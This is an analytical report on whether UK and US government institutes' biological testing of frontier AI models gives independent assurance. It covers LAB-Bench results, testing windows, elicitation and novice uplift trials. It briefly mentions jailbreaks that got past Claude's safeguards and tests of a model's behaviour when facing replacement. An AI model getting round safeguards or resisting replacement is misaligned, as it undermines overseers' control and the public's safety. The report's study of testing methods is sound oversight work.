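# Whether government biological testing of frontier AI models gives independent assurance

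## What governments test, and what would make the result independent

Since November 2023, the British and American governments have each run an institute that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Some of this work is pre-deployment testing, in which the institute gets the model before the developer releases it. The developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also test for this danger themselves, and they decide whether to release a model. So it isn't obvious what a government test adds, and even supporters of the testing disagree about it.

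### How a language model could help someone do harm

Chatbots are trained on scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology, among other things, and what they learn could help a would-be attacker in roughly four ways. They could sort reliable information from the contradictory material on the internet. They could suggest what to try next when a user describes a failed experiment, which no ordinary website does. They could help alter an organism or design a new threat. They could also help with planning, from the order of the steps to gathering materials.

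Troubleshooting matters because people learn much laboratory skill at the bench and rarely write it down, which has probably held back many amateurs. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic gives two further reasons to single out biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised kits have already made materials easier to get. Anthropic still considers the scenario low probability and high impact.

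The important measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. The AI Safety Institute (2024) published early British research on misuse in general in its first statement of approach. The research found that web search and language models often gave users about the same level of information. In some cases the models were better coaches, but they were also wrong often enough that they might set a novice back. The institute also reported that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This is good evidence that models were improving on such questions, but weak evidence of danger, since a model can pass an exam and still be little use in a laboratory.

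### How a developer judges its own model

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and runs code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is a fair specimen of a developer's biological assessment. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.)

Much of the work consists of knowledge tests. These are usually benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so a model's results can be compared with those of other models or people. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, though even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than the other models but scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with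 PhDs.

In red-teaming, experts spend hours trying to get dangerous help from a model, often using a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests. OpenAI gave seven experts three to five hours each with its agent. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, especially for graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could delay a semi-experienced person by months. A separate group from Signature Science, a national-security contractor, found no significant uplift in designing new threats beyond what existing resources offer.

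Uplift trials give the most direct evidence and are the most expensive. Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. All of them had the internet, and one group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the people with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic concedes that a written plan is far from a working weapon. Its one laboratory pilot, run in 2024 with eight participants and basic protocols, found no uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet.

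Developers then have to use this evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so, but treated it as High as a precaution. Anthropic had similarly applied stricter safeguards, then called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background. Its later thresholds are CB-1, for meaningful help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards: refusals, filters, monitoring and rules on who gets access.

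No benchmark score settled either decision. The company made a judgment in each case and leaned towards caution. But an outsider would struggle to tell a company that should have declared a threshold crossed, and did not, from one whose model is safe. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that Members of Parliament who investigated the matter in 2026 heard that developers apply different thresholds and still judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

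### Two institutes, neither with a veto

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary launched Britain's AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025; UK AISI is the usual short form for both names. It had two dozen researchers in early 2024. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. The figures come from *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express.

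The American institute dates from the same month. President Biden's executive order on AI led to its creation within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and that autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI is the most convenient name for all three periods.

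The centre's last change of name altered very little else. The task list on the page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* in November 2026 is almost word for word the one in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Both lists include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as biosecurity and chemical weapons. Both also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is an awkward duty for a body that examines American companies.

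Neither institute licenses models. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute described itself as "not a regulator" and its work as "a secondary check". It did not aim to designate any system as safe, gave no warranty that its feedback was accurate, and took no responsibility for release decisions. The two institutes put a similar disclaimer on their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet later that year. UK AISI also cannot demand a model. Access is voluntary, meaning that a developer grants it by agreement and may lawfully refuse. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and only legislation could change that.

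### Measuring, checking and approving

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, in this case that a model's biological risk is as low as its developer says. Public discussion of government testing tends to treat three activities as one, though they bear on this claim very differently.

Measuring an ability produces a number or a description, such as how many virology questions a model answers correctly or how far an expert got with it in a day. Checking a developer's claim, for example that a model falls below the High level or that its filters stop dangerous requests, means looking for evidence that would overturn it. The tester needs to know exactly what the company claims and see at least some of its evidence. Approving a release requires the authority to refuse it. A government can measure a great deal without approving anything, which is roughly the current position in both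 countries. Checking a claim falls somewhere between measuring and approving. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists independent verification of company claims among the benefits of outside testing, but adds that the science is too young for a test to certify a system as safe.

How much confidence a clean result deserves depends on how likely the test was to catch a false claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-informed outsider sees a 10% chance that the developer's claim is false, and a government test then finds no problem. If the test would catch a false claim 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the outsider's doubt should fall to about 2%. If it would catch a false claim only 20% of the time, the doubt should fall only to about 8%, so the clean result adds little assurance. Independence helps by raising the catch rate,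 because a tester who repeats the company's own test on the company's terms will tend to miss whatever the company missed.

Six questions go a long way towards settling how good a particular test was.

1. Who decides on access? Under the voluntary agreements the developer does, though other governments can interfere. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount from press reports, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews.

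2. How much time does the tester get, and with which version of the model? The AI Security Institute describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks with checking and reporting, tests with manual work take one to two weeks to run, and full expert red-teaming, perhaps with an uplift study, takes several. It wants the helpful-only model as well as the one the public will get, and the ability to switch safeguards on and off. The version can even shift under a tester's hands. While SecureBio was examining ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, the product's behaviour apparently changed: it began answering after one short burst of reasoning, and on some questions it scored below an older model.

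3. Who builds the tests? Models learn the tests that circulate widely, which is why governments need some of their own, as Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks with CAISI, argued in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential and wants guarantees that developers will not log its queries. It also writes up its methods and drafts its report before it receives the model. Borrowed tests carry a different risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both use SecureBio's virology questions, so a government that relied on the same set would share any blind spots in it.

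4. How well does the tester draw out the model's abilities? The term for this is elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and computing power. Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound for that reason, and the AI Security Institute admitted to having "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated attacker might achieve.

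5. Who may publish? UK AISI aims to release a selection of its results and holds back proprietary, sensitive and national-security material. CAISI has published little of what it found under its agreements. Secrecy has obvious merits when the subject is biological weapons, but any confidence a secret result produces stays with the few people who have read it.

6. What happens after a bad result? Xander Davies, who leads a red team at UK AISI, told the New York Times that his team shares its findings with the companies, who "try to fix it, report something back to us". Nothing obliges them to. The MPs' own report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when public and company assessments differ.

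### Two views of what the testing is for

Some people see the institutes as a real outside check. Sunak said in the New York Times report that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that checking it is the job of democratic institutions. Officials have no product to sell, and they can choose which risks to examine. They also know things about the intentions of hostile groups that no company knows. Anthropic acknowledges this and writes that it has "benefited immensely" from its work with both institutes. Supporters can also point out that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that developers, according to Davies, strengthen their systems together with his team. The AI Security Institute argues that outside evaluation, even without legal force, gives companies a reason to put their best efforts into safety.

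On the other view, testing mainly gives the government knowledge and skill. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, spoke of "building scientific capability inside government" in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, and UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. Ministers learn how fast the models' abilities are growing, officials can prepare, and the civil service gains technical people it would otherwise struggle to hire. The government gains all this even if no developer ever changes a release because of a test, but these gains don't in themselves give the public assurance. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that UK AISI's approach was so far failing to provide that assurance and that statutory powers should replace the voluntary arrangement. That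 criticism is compatible with valuing UK AISI, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri call highly effective. They want it to put more of its effort into research and into building up a British assurance industry.

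## The joint US and UK test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most capable language models. The US and UK government institutes had both tested it before the release, and they published their findings on 19 November. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes first joint test results* (2024) described this as the first time the two had shared results from parallel pre-deployment testing. The technical report bears the names of US AISI, as CAISI was then called, and UK AISI.

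The model and most of the questions the institutes asked it are long obsolete, but the biology part of the report is still unusually detailed for a government test. Outsiders can see what CAISI asked, what help the model got, how the scoring worked and what the testers doubted, which is enough to judge how much assurance the result could support.

### From first access to publication

The institutes say Anthropic gave them access for a limited period, but they don't say how many days. Staff began with trial runs on a development set, a separate batch of tasks for finding faults in the test itself. They read the results by hand, looking for anything that might have held the model back, and changed the prompts and surrounding software before running the full tests. In a final review, they found and fixed a few more bugs in the test tasks. The institutes sent their initial findings to Anthropic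 before the model came out on 22 October, and published the results four weeks after its release.

The trial runs matter because an ordinary software fault can make a model look less capable than it is. In the biology tests, for example, CAISI found that models made formatting errors when they ran code, so it adjusted the set-up to prevent them.

For comparison, the institutes also tested the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. They tuned their software mainly to the two Claude models because they wanted a cautious estimate of whether the new one was ahead in skills that could do harm, so a small gap between Claude and an OpenAI model may come from the tuning. They also spent much less on each task than a human worker would cost, and they acknowledge that a bigger budget might have produced higher scores.

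### Five sets of questions

The biology questions came from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark that the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse built around the practical work of a biologist. It has 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. CAISI preferred it to textbook-style tests because models already scored close to experts on those, so a few extra points would have revealed little about risk. It used five of the categories, with 1,166 questions between them:

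- SeqQA: 600 questions on reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences
- TableQA: 244 questions on tables in research papers
- FigQA: 181 questions on figures in research papers
- ProtocolQA: 108 questions on laboratory protocols and how to fix them
- CloningScenarios: 33 questions on multi-step plans for molecular cloning, in which researchers join pieces of DNA and copy them

CAISI thought SeqQA, ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios might bear most closely on biological risk.

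LAB-Bench includes scores from PhD-level biologists, and CAISI tried to make the comparison with them fair. The biologists could use software on two parts of the benchmark, SeqQA and CloningScenarios, so CAISI let the models run Python code on those parts, with standard packages for handling sequences and simulating cloning.

Unanswered questions also complicated the comparison. LAB-Bench lets people and models abstain by choosing "Insufficient Information". CAISI required the models to answer every question and counted the share they got right. It couldn't go back and require the same of the biologists, so it gave them the average score of a random guess for each question they had skipped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they answered 80 of 100 four-option questions and got 64 right. Random guesses on the other 20 would add 5 correct answers on average, so their adjusted score would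 be 69%. Real experts who had to guess would probably have ruled out an option or two and beaten chance. The adjusted baseline is therefore likely to be a little low, which makes the models look slightly stronger than they should. In a test for danger, this is safer than making them look weaker.

### Claude's results against the experts

The report has bar charts but no printed biology scores, so readers depend on the institutes' descriptions. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had tools on the two parts of the test that allowed them. It was significantly weaker than the human experts on CloningScenarios, ProtocolQA and FigQA, about level with them on TableQA, and slightly better on SeqQA.

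CAISI then ran the same tests without the tools, and the model scored significantly below the experts on every part except TableQA. The tools had made a large difference on SeqQA and no clear difference on CloningScenarios. This comparison is the report's clearest evidence of how much elicitation matters. A tester who had tried only the bare model would have concluded that it was well short of expert level with DNA sequences, and that conclusion would not have held for anyone who could run a few free software packages.

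CAISI also repeated the original LAB-Bench procedure, with no tools and with abstentions allowed. Models skipped more questions than the biologists had and were still less accurate on the ones they answered. The comparison favors the biologists because in many cases they had needed tools to reach their scores.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a short summary for general readers, described the model's performance as comparable to the other models and below the experts in most instances. The ProtocolQA result offers some reassurance about biological weapons, since help with failed experiments is one of the main worries. But a model that is much worse than someone with a PhD can still help a novice if it is better than the internet. LAB-Bench has no score for a novice with a search engine, so it can't measure uplift.

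### How small a difference could the test detect?

The standard error measures how much a model's score would typically differ on another set of questions of the same kind. If each answer is either right or wrong, a model with accuracy *p* on *N* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). This is largest at 50% accuracy, where it comes to 8.7 percentage points on the 33 CloningScenarios questions and 2.0 points on the 600 SeqQA questions.

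| Part | Questions | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Gap between two models that would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | 2.0 points | 6 points |
| TableQA | 244 | 3.2 points | 9 points |
| FigQA | 181 | 3.7 points | 10 points |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 4.8 points | 13 points |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | 8.7 points | 24 points |

The last column is 1.96 × √2 times the standard error, the usual 95% standard for two scores with independent errors. Because all the models answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question could detect somewhat smaller gaps, but the institutes published only averages. A real gap of the size in that column would meet the 95% standard only about half the time. A real gap would have to be about 34 points on CloningScenarios and 8 on SeqQA to meet it four times in five.

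The finding that tools had no clear effect on cloning is weak. Tools could have helped Claude answer five more of the 33 questions, a gain of 15 points, and CAISI would have had trouble telling that from luck. The finding that Claude trailed the experts on cloning is stronger. If the experts' score were exact, a gap of about 17 points would be enough to distinguish from luck, and CAISI described the model as significantly weaker. But the experts' score isn't exact. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the benchmark's successor, repeats an old caution about the human scores on the cloning questions in particular.

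The charts have error bars of one standard error either way, a range that misses the true figure about a third of the time. The bars account only for chance in which questions were in the set, not for the effects of the prompts, the tools or the time the testers had to improve them.

### What the institutes left open

The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was, or was not, safe or fit for release. They called the findings preliminary and partial. They expected ordinary users to find ways of getting better performance that the institutes had missed, and they thought a longer test, with more resources and more ways of running the model, would have supported firmer conclusions.

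In biology, CAISI tested practical research skills but not knowledge of biological weapons or anything else plainly dangerous. That is understandable in a test meant for publication, but it makes the evidence indirect. CAISI also pointed out that multiple-choice tests are most informative when a model does much worse than experts. Once it matches them, testers need other evidence, such as studies of people doing real laboratory work with the model's help. By this standard, the ProtocolQA result was mildly reassuring, while the SeqQA result showed only that more evidence was needed.

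UK AISI also assessed the model's biological capabilities but published none of those findings, so readers can't tell whether they agreed with the American results. It published much more on cybersecurity, including results on 47 hacking challenges. Of these, 32 were developed privately, partly to make them less likely to appear in a model's training data. The published biology testing lacked this safeguard because it used LAB-Bench, which anyone could download.

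A more important omission for independence is that CAISI did not compare its biology results with Anthropic's own or with any threshold Anthropic had set. It measured an ability carefully and by its own methods, but it did not check Anthropic's claims. The closest thing to a check was in another part of the exercise, which covered misuse in general. There, both institutes often got past the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into answering harmful requests.

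### The o1 test in December

The institutes published a second joint report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), on 18 December 2024. OpenAI had released o1 on 5 December. The institutes used the same five parts of LAB-Bench and again published only the American biology results. According to the report, experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped CAISI with the biology.

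In the main test, o1 seemed weaker than the human experts on every part except TableQA, where it did about as well as they did. With tools, it came close to the experts on SeqQA. Overall, it performed similarly to the best comparison models, which now included the upgraded Claude.

CAISI added two experiments that are more useful for judging the test than for judging o1. In one, it ran the model 20 times on each CloningScenarios question and took the most frequent answer. With tools, o1 matched the experts under this method, though it had been weaker on a single try. A patient user could do the same, so the single-try score understated what the model could offer. CAISI did not repeat the experiment on SeqQA because running 600 questions 20 times would have cost too much.

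The other experiment tested the long-standing suspicion that models find the right multiple-choice answer by eliminating the wrong ones. CAISI took 200 SeqQA questions, 40 from each of five types, and removed the options. On four of the five types, o1 and most of the other models did worse. The exception was a type that asks how many pieces are left after an enzyme cuts a DNA strand, where the options had apparently been little help. Many of o1's wrong answers in the new format were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379, which a biologist might well consider good enough. Multiple choice therefore probably overstates the models' ability, and requiring exact free answers probably understates it somewhat.

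The institutes tested an early version of o1 that did not have all the safeguards of the public release and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They built in ways to recover from these errors and ran all the tests, then fixed the remaining problems and ran them all again. They made no claim about any other version of o1, including the public release. CAISI added that it remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities translated into real-world risk.

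### How quickly LAB-Bench aged

Less than a year later, LAB-Bench results no longer gave much reassurance. In September 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported results on four of the five parts that CAISI had used, all but TableQA. The model matched or exceeded the human baseline on three of them without search or biology software. Although Anthropic's set-up differed from CAISI's by including ten worked examples in each prompt, the upward trend is clear.

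Laurent and colleagues, who made LAB-Bench, reached a similar view. They found models near the maximum score, or above human level, in several categories, and they acknowledge that they had made concessions, such as multiple-choice answers, to keep the grading simple. Their replacement has more than 1,900 tasks. Most require a written answer, and some require the model to find the right paper or data file. Accuracy is between 26% and 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model.

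The new cloning part is harder and far closer to real work, because it requires a complete experimental design, but its 14 tasks are too few for a precise score. At 50% accuracy, the standard error would be about 13 percentage points. The new set is also public, so it will probably become less useful over time in the same way.

Anthropic's use of LAB-Bench also limits what a government can learn from running it. An institute that asks the same questions can usefully confirm that the company reported its score honestly, but its test will miss whatever the company's test missed.

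### What a short test window does to a result

Neither joint report gives the length of the access period, and few such periods are on public record. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether UK AISI had received the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government doesn't give a running commentary on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

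Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the few exceptions. Anthropic gave UK AISI an early version on 22 September 2025 and published the institute's first findings in a system card dated the same month, so the testers had about eight days at most. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) put the window at a week or less, and at a week for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic wrote that the findings came "on fairly short notice". They concerned the model's behaviour when it faced replacement, not biology, but the time pressure would be the same. In April 2026 UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the announcement, according to the New York Times report on the institute, but this doesn't show how long the institute had had the model.

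The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, and a 2026 US order has a 30-day access period. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, testers can run existing benchmarks and basic red-teaming, which catch the obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, build software to suit the model or repeat runs that went wrong. UK AISI estimates that it needs several weeks for full expert red-teaming.

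A government with little time to test a model is therefore more likely to use ready-made tests such as LAB-Bench, which the developer can run just as well. This makes the government's testing less independent, even if nobody at the company interferes.

A lack of time also biases the result. Sampling error is about as likely to make a model look too strong as too weak, but a lack of time mostly makes it look too weak, because testers leave faults unfixed and better methods untried. Error bars don't capture this bias. With o1, testers needed a second full run to deal with the tool-calling faults and 20 tries per question to get expert-level cloning answers. A team with only a few days might not have managed either.

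A small budget can limit testing in the same way as a lack of time. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July 2026 briefing on hacking, in which UK AISI warned that cheap tests risk underestimating what models can do. CAISI's decision to skip the repeated runs on SeqQA suggests that biology testers face the same limit.

Developers have reasons to keep testing periods short, since longer ones tie up staff and can delay a release. A model may also change so much in 20 business days that the testers end up examining a different model from the one released. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks and suggest that a company with only a week to offer could let testers see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which would give steadier estimates from fewer runs. This would help with the randomness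 in the model's answers but wouldn't give testers more time to write a better test.

The other remedy is to continue testing after release. In their report on Claude, the institutes planned more extensive post-release tests, as far as their agreements with companies allowed, and UK AISI says it normally tests models both before and after deployment. Testers then no longer have to finish before the launch date, but the model is already public. A bad result can still lead to stronger safeguards or a withdrawal, though it comes too late to delay the release.

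## UK AISI's own biology tests and the evidence from laboratories

LAB-Bench was public, mostly multiple-choice, and developed outside UK AISI. UK AISI has since built its own private set of biology tests. The fullest public account of them is its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems. By the report's measurements, the best models went from performing well below biology specialists to well above them in about three years.

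Two studies published in February 2026 bear on whether amateurs have become more dangerous as a result. Novices spent a summer in a laboratory in one study and worked on biology problems at a computer in the other. The results look contradictory at first, and the reasons they differ are important for interpreting a government's test scores.

### Questions, faults and written plans

UK AISI's simplest tests are two sets of more than 280 questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. The model must write its own answers, and the institute developed the questions privately, so the tests avoid two of LAB-Bench's weaknesses.

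Human experts scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In 2022 the best models scored about 40% lower than the biology experts. Models overtook the experts in early 2024 and were up to 60% ahead by 2025. These percentages are relative to the experts' score, so the leading model got roughly 61% of the biology questions right (38 × 1.6). That lead of about 23 points is far too large to come from a lucky choice of questions, because the standard error on 280 questions is at most three points. The experts are a slightly imprecise benchmark. Most discussion of the results refers to PhD-level biologists, but the institute also accepted equivalent professionals, such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy, who may have spent little of that time in a laboratory.

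Some of the questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for advice. A model first beat the experts on these questions in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model UK AISI tested did. The best model's score was almost 90% higher than the biology experts' 44%, or about 83%. A separate test adds photographs like those a struggling beginner might take, such as one of a contaminated dish. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on its three tasks. The models' advice on pictures was much worse than a PhD student's until mid-2025, when they beat the experts at this too.

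Language models mark the written troubleshooting answers, which is a possible weakness. A marker that gives higher marks to long, confident answers would overrate other language models. UK AISI says checking its automatic markers is a significant focus of its work.

The institute also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Two grading models score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means it lacks at least one essential component. Staff then had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check whether the scores were reliable. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024.

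Models do less well at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They can now find the sequences they need in online databases, even from high-level instructions, but they struggle to complete a design. For example, they may join the parts in the wrong order.

The tests above measure the model alone, but another experiment measured uplift, or how much a model helps people. Non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with only the internet, and the odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times higher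 would mean 34% succeeded with a model, which is 3.4 times as many. If half had succeeded, the figure with a model would be 82%, less than twice as many. UK AISI gives neither group's success rate, so outsiders can't tell which example is closer. The headline also refers to "dangerous lab work", although the participants in this experiment only wrote protocols.

The institute has also tested novices in a wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals. It reports that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Neither finding establishes uplift. Novices sometimes succeed without a model, and the institute publishes no comparison with a group that had only the internet. Heavier use may not have caused the higher success rate, since a persistent person will probably both ask the model more questions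 and repeat more failed experiments.

### Missing names and numbers

UK AISI does not name models or companies in its results, saying it wants to illustrate trends rather than rank developers. It withholds the content of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It also does not report how many experts each baseline is based on or how many people wrote protocols. For its laboratory work, it does not report how many people took part, how long they had or what they tried to do.

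Keeping the tasks secret is easy to defend, but withholding the sample sizes is harder to defend because they would not help anyone make a virus. UK AISI has been more open about its hacking research. It commissioned a randomised trial of how much AI helps less-skilled attackers, and RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* gives the number of participants (157) and the dates (September 2025 to January 2026).

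The report's biggest weakness as assurance is that it doesn't name the models. A reader who doubts a company's statement that its model falls below a biological threshold can't find that model on UK AISI's charts. UK AISI says it assesses systems against the companies' own thresholds, which would come closest to checking a developer's claim, but the report includes none of the results. Developers and ministers may well have seen them. Other readers get good evidence about the industry but almost none about any individual product.

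UK AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't retrain them on specialised material, doesn't give them as much computing power as they could use, and doesn't always build software to suit each one. It gets access to models through the developers' interfaces, sometimes before release and sometimes with safeguards that differ from the public version's. It also doesn't disclose how long it had access to each one.

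The institute hoped to release more from its laboratory work and planned regular editions of the report. Its 2026 blog shows little sign of either so far. By late October, AISI had published two chemistry and biology posts, both on the 26th. One examines whether leaving hazardous data out of the training of openly available protein models works as a safeguard, and reports that the method is effective and selective, though further training may undo it. The other asks whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, controls on access to those tools would be weaker. Both questions are useful for policy, but neither post updates the 2025 scores or adds numbers to the laboratory studies.

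Over the same months, UK AISI published evaluations of the hacking abilities of three named models, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. Biology is more sensitive, which probably explains part of the contrast. But developers publish comparable biology scores themselves, so sensitivity doesn't explain why UK AISI can't say whether a named model outperformed the institute's experts.

### A summer in the laboratory

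The best public evidence on what novices can do in a laboratory comes from outside government. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

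Participants worked alone and were given objectives but no protocols. They were taught only safety and, in a four-hour course, how to use language models. All five tasks used harmless materials. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the team registered its main measure of success before the study began.

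That measure was completion of all three central tasks, which four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) achieved. The result gives no sign that the models helped, but it is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few finishers, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

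Results on individual tasks were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the model group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the others, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped somewhat, but they might not have helped at all, and they very probably didn't triple the success rate on a typical task.

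Heavier users of the models were not clearly better at cell culture. The estimate is imprecise enough (an odds ratio of 1.39, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73) to be consistent with what UK AISI saw in its own laboratory, though the two findings seem to conflict. The five people who finished with only the internet are a bigger problem for the institute, because they show how little can be concluded from the fact alone that novices with a model can succeed.

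Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, carried out the trial. Its funders were the Frontier Model Forum (the large AI developers' industry body), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board that advised on the design and authorised publication, and staff at several AI companies helped with the design or running of the study. According to the paper, the funders had no authority over either. The registered plan and the blind judging of samples are good protection against a funder's influence. Still, the evidence doesn't come from a body independent of the industry, and the industry would have welcomed the result.

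### Larger gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Its 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets, including LAB-Bench and several tests by SecureBio. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had scientific training and could program. They typically did one long coding task each, either with or without models.

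Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, like the result of the British protocol experiment. The gain was larger on SecureBio's virology questions, where novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, and experts scored 22.2%.

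Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison between novices with and without models is more reliable. That comparison is also limited, because the results on the written questions rest mainly on ten people and everyone knew whether they had a model.

| Study | Task | Internet only | With models | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
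|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus | Not published | Not published | Odds 4.7 times higher (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solve biology problems at a computer | About 5% | Over 17% | Odds 4.16 times higher (2.63 to 6.87) |
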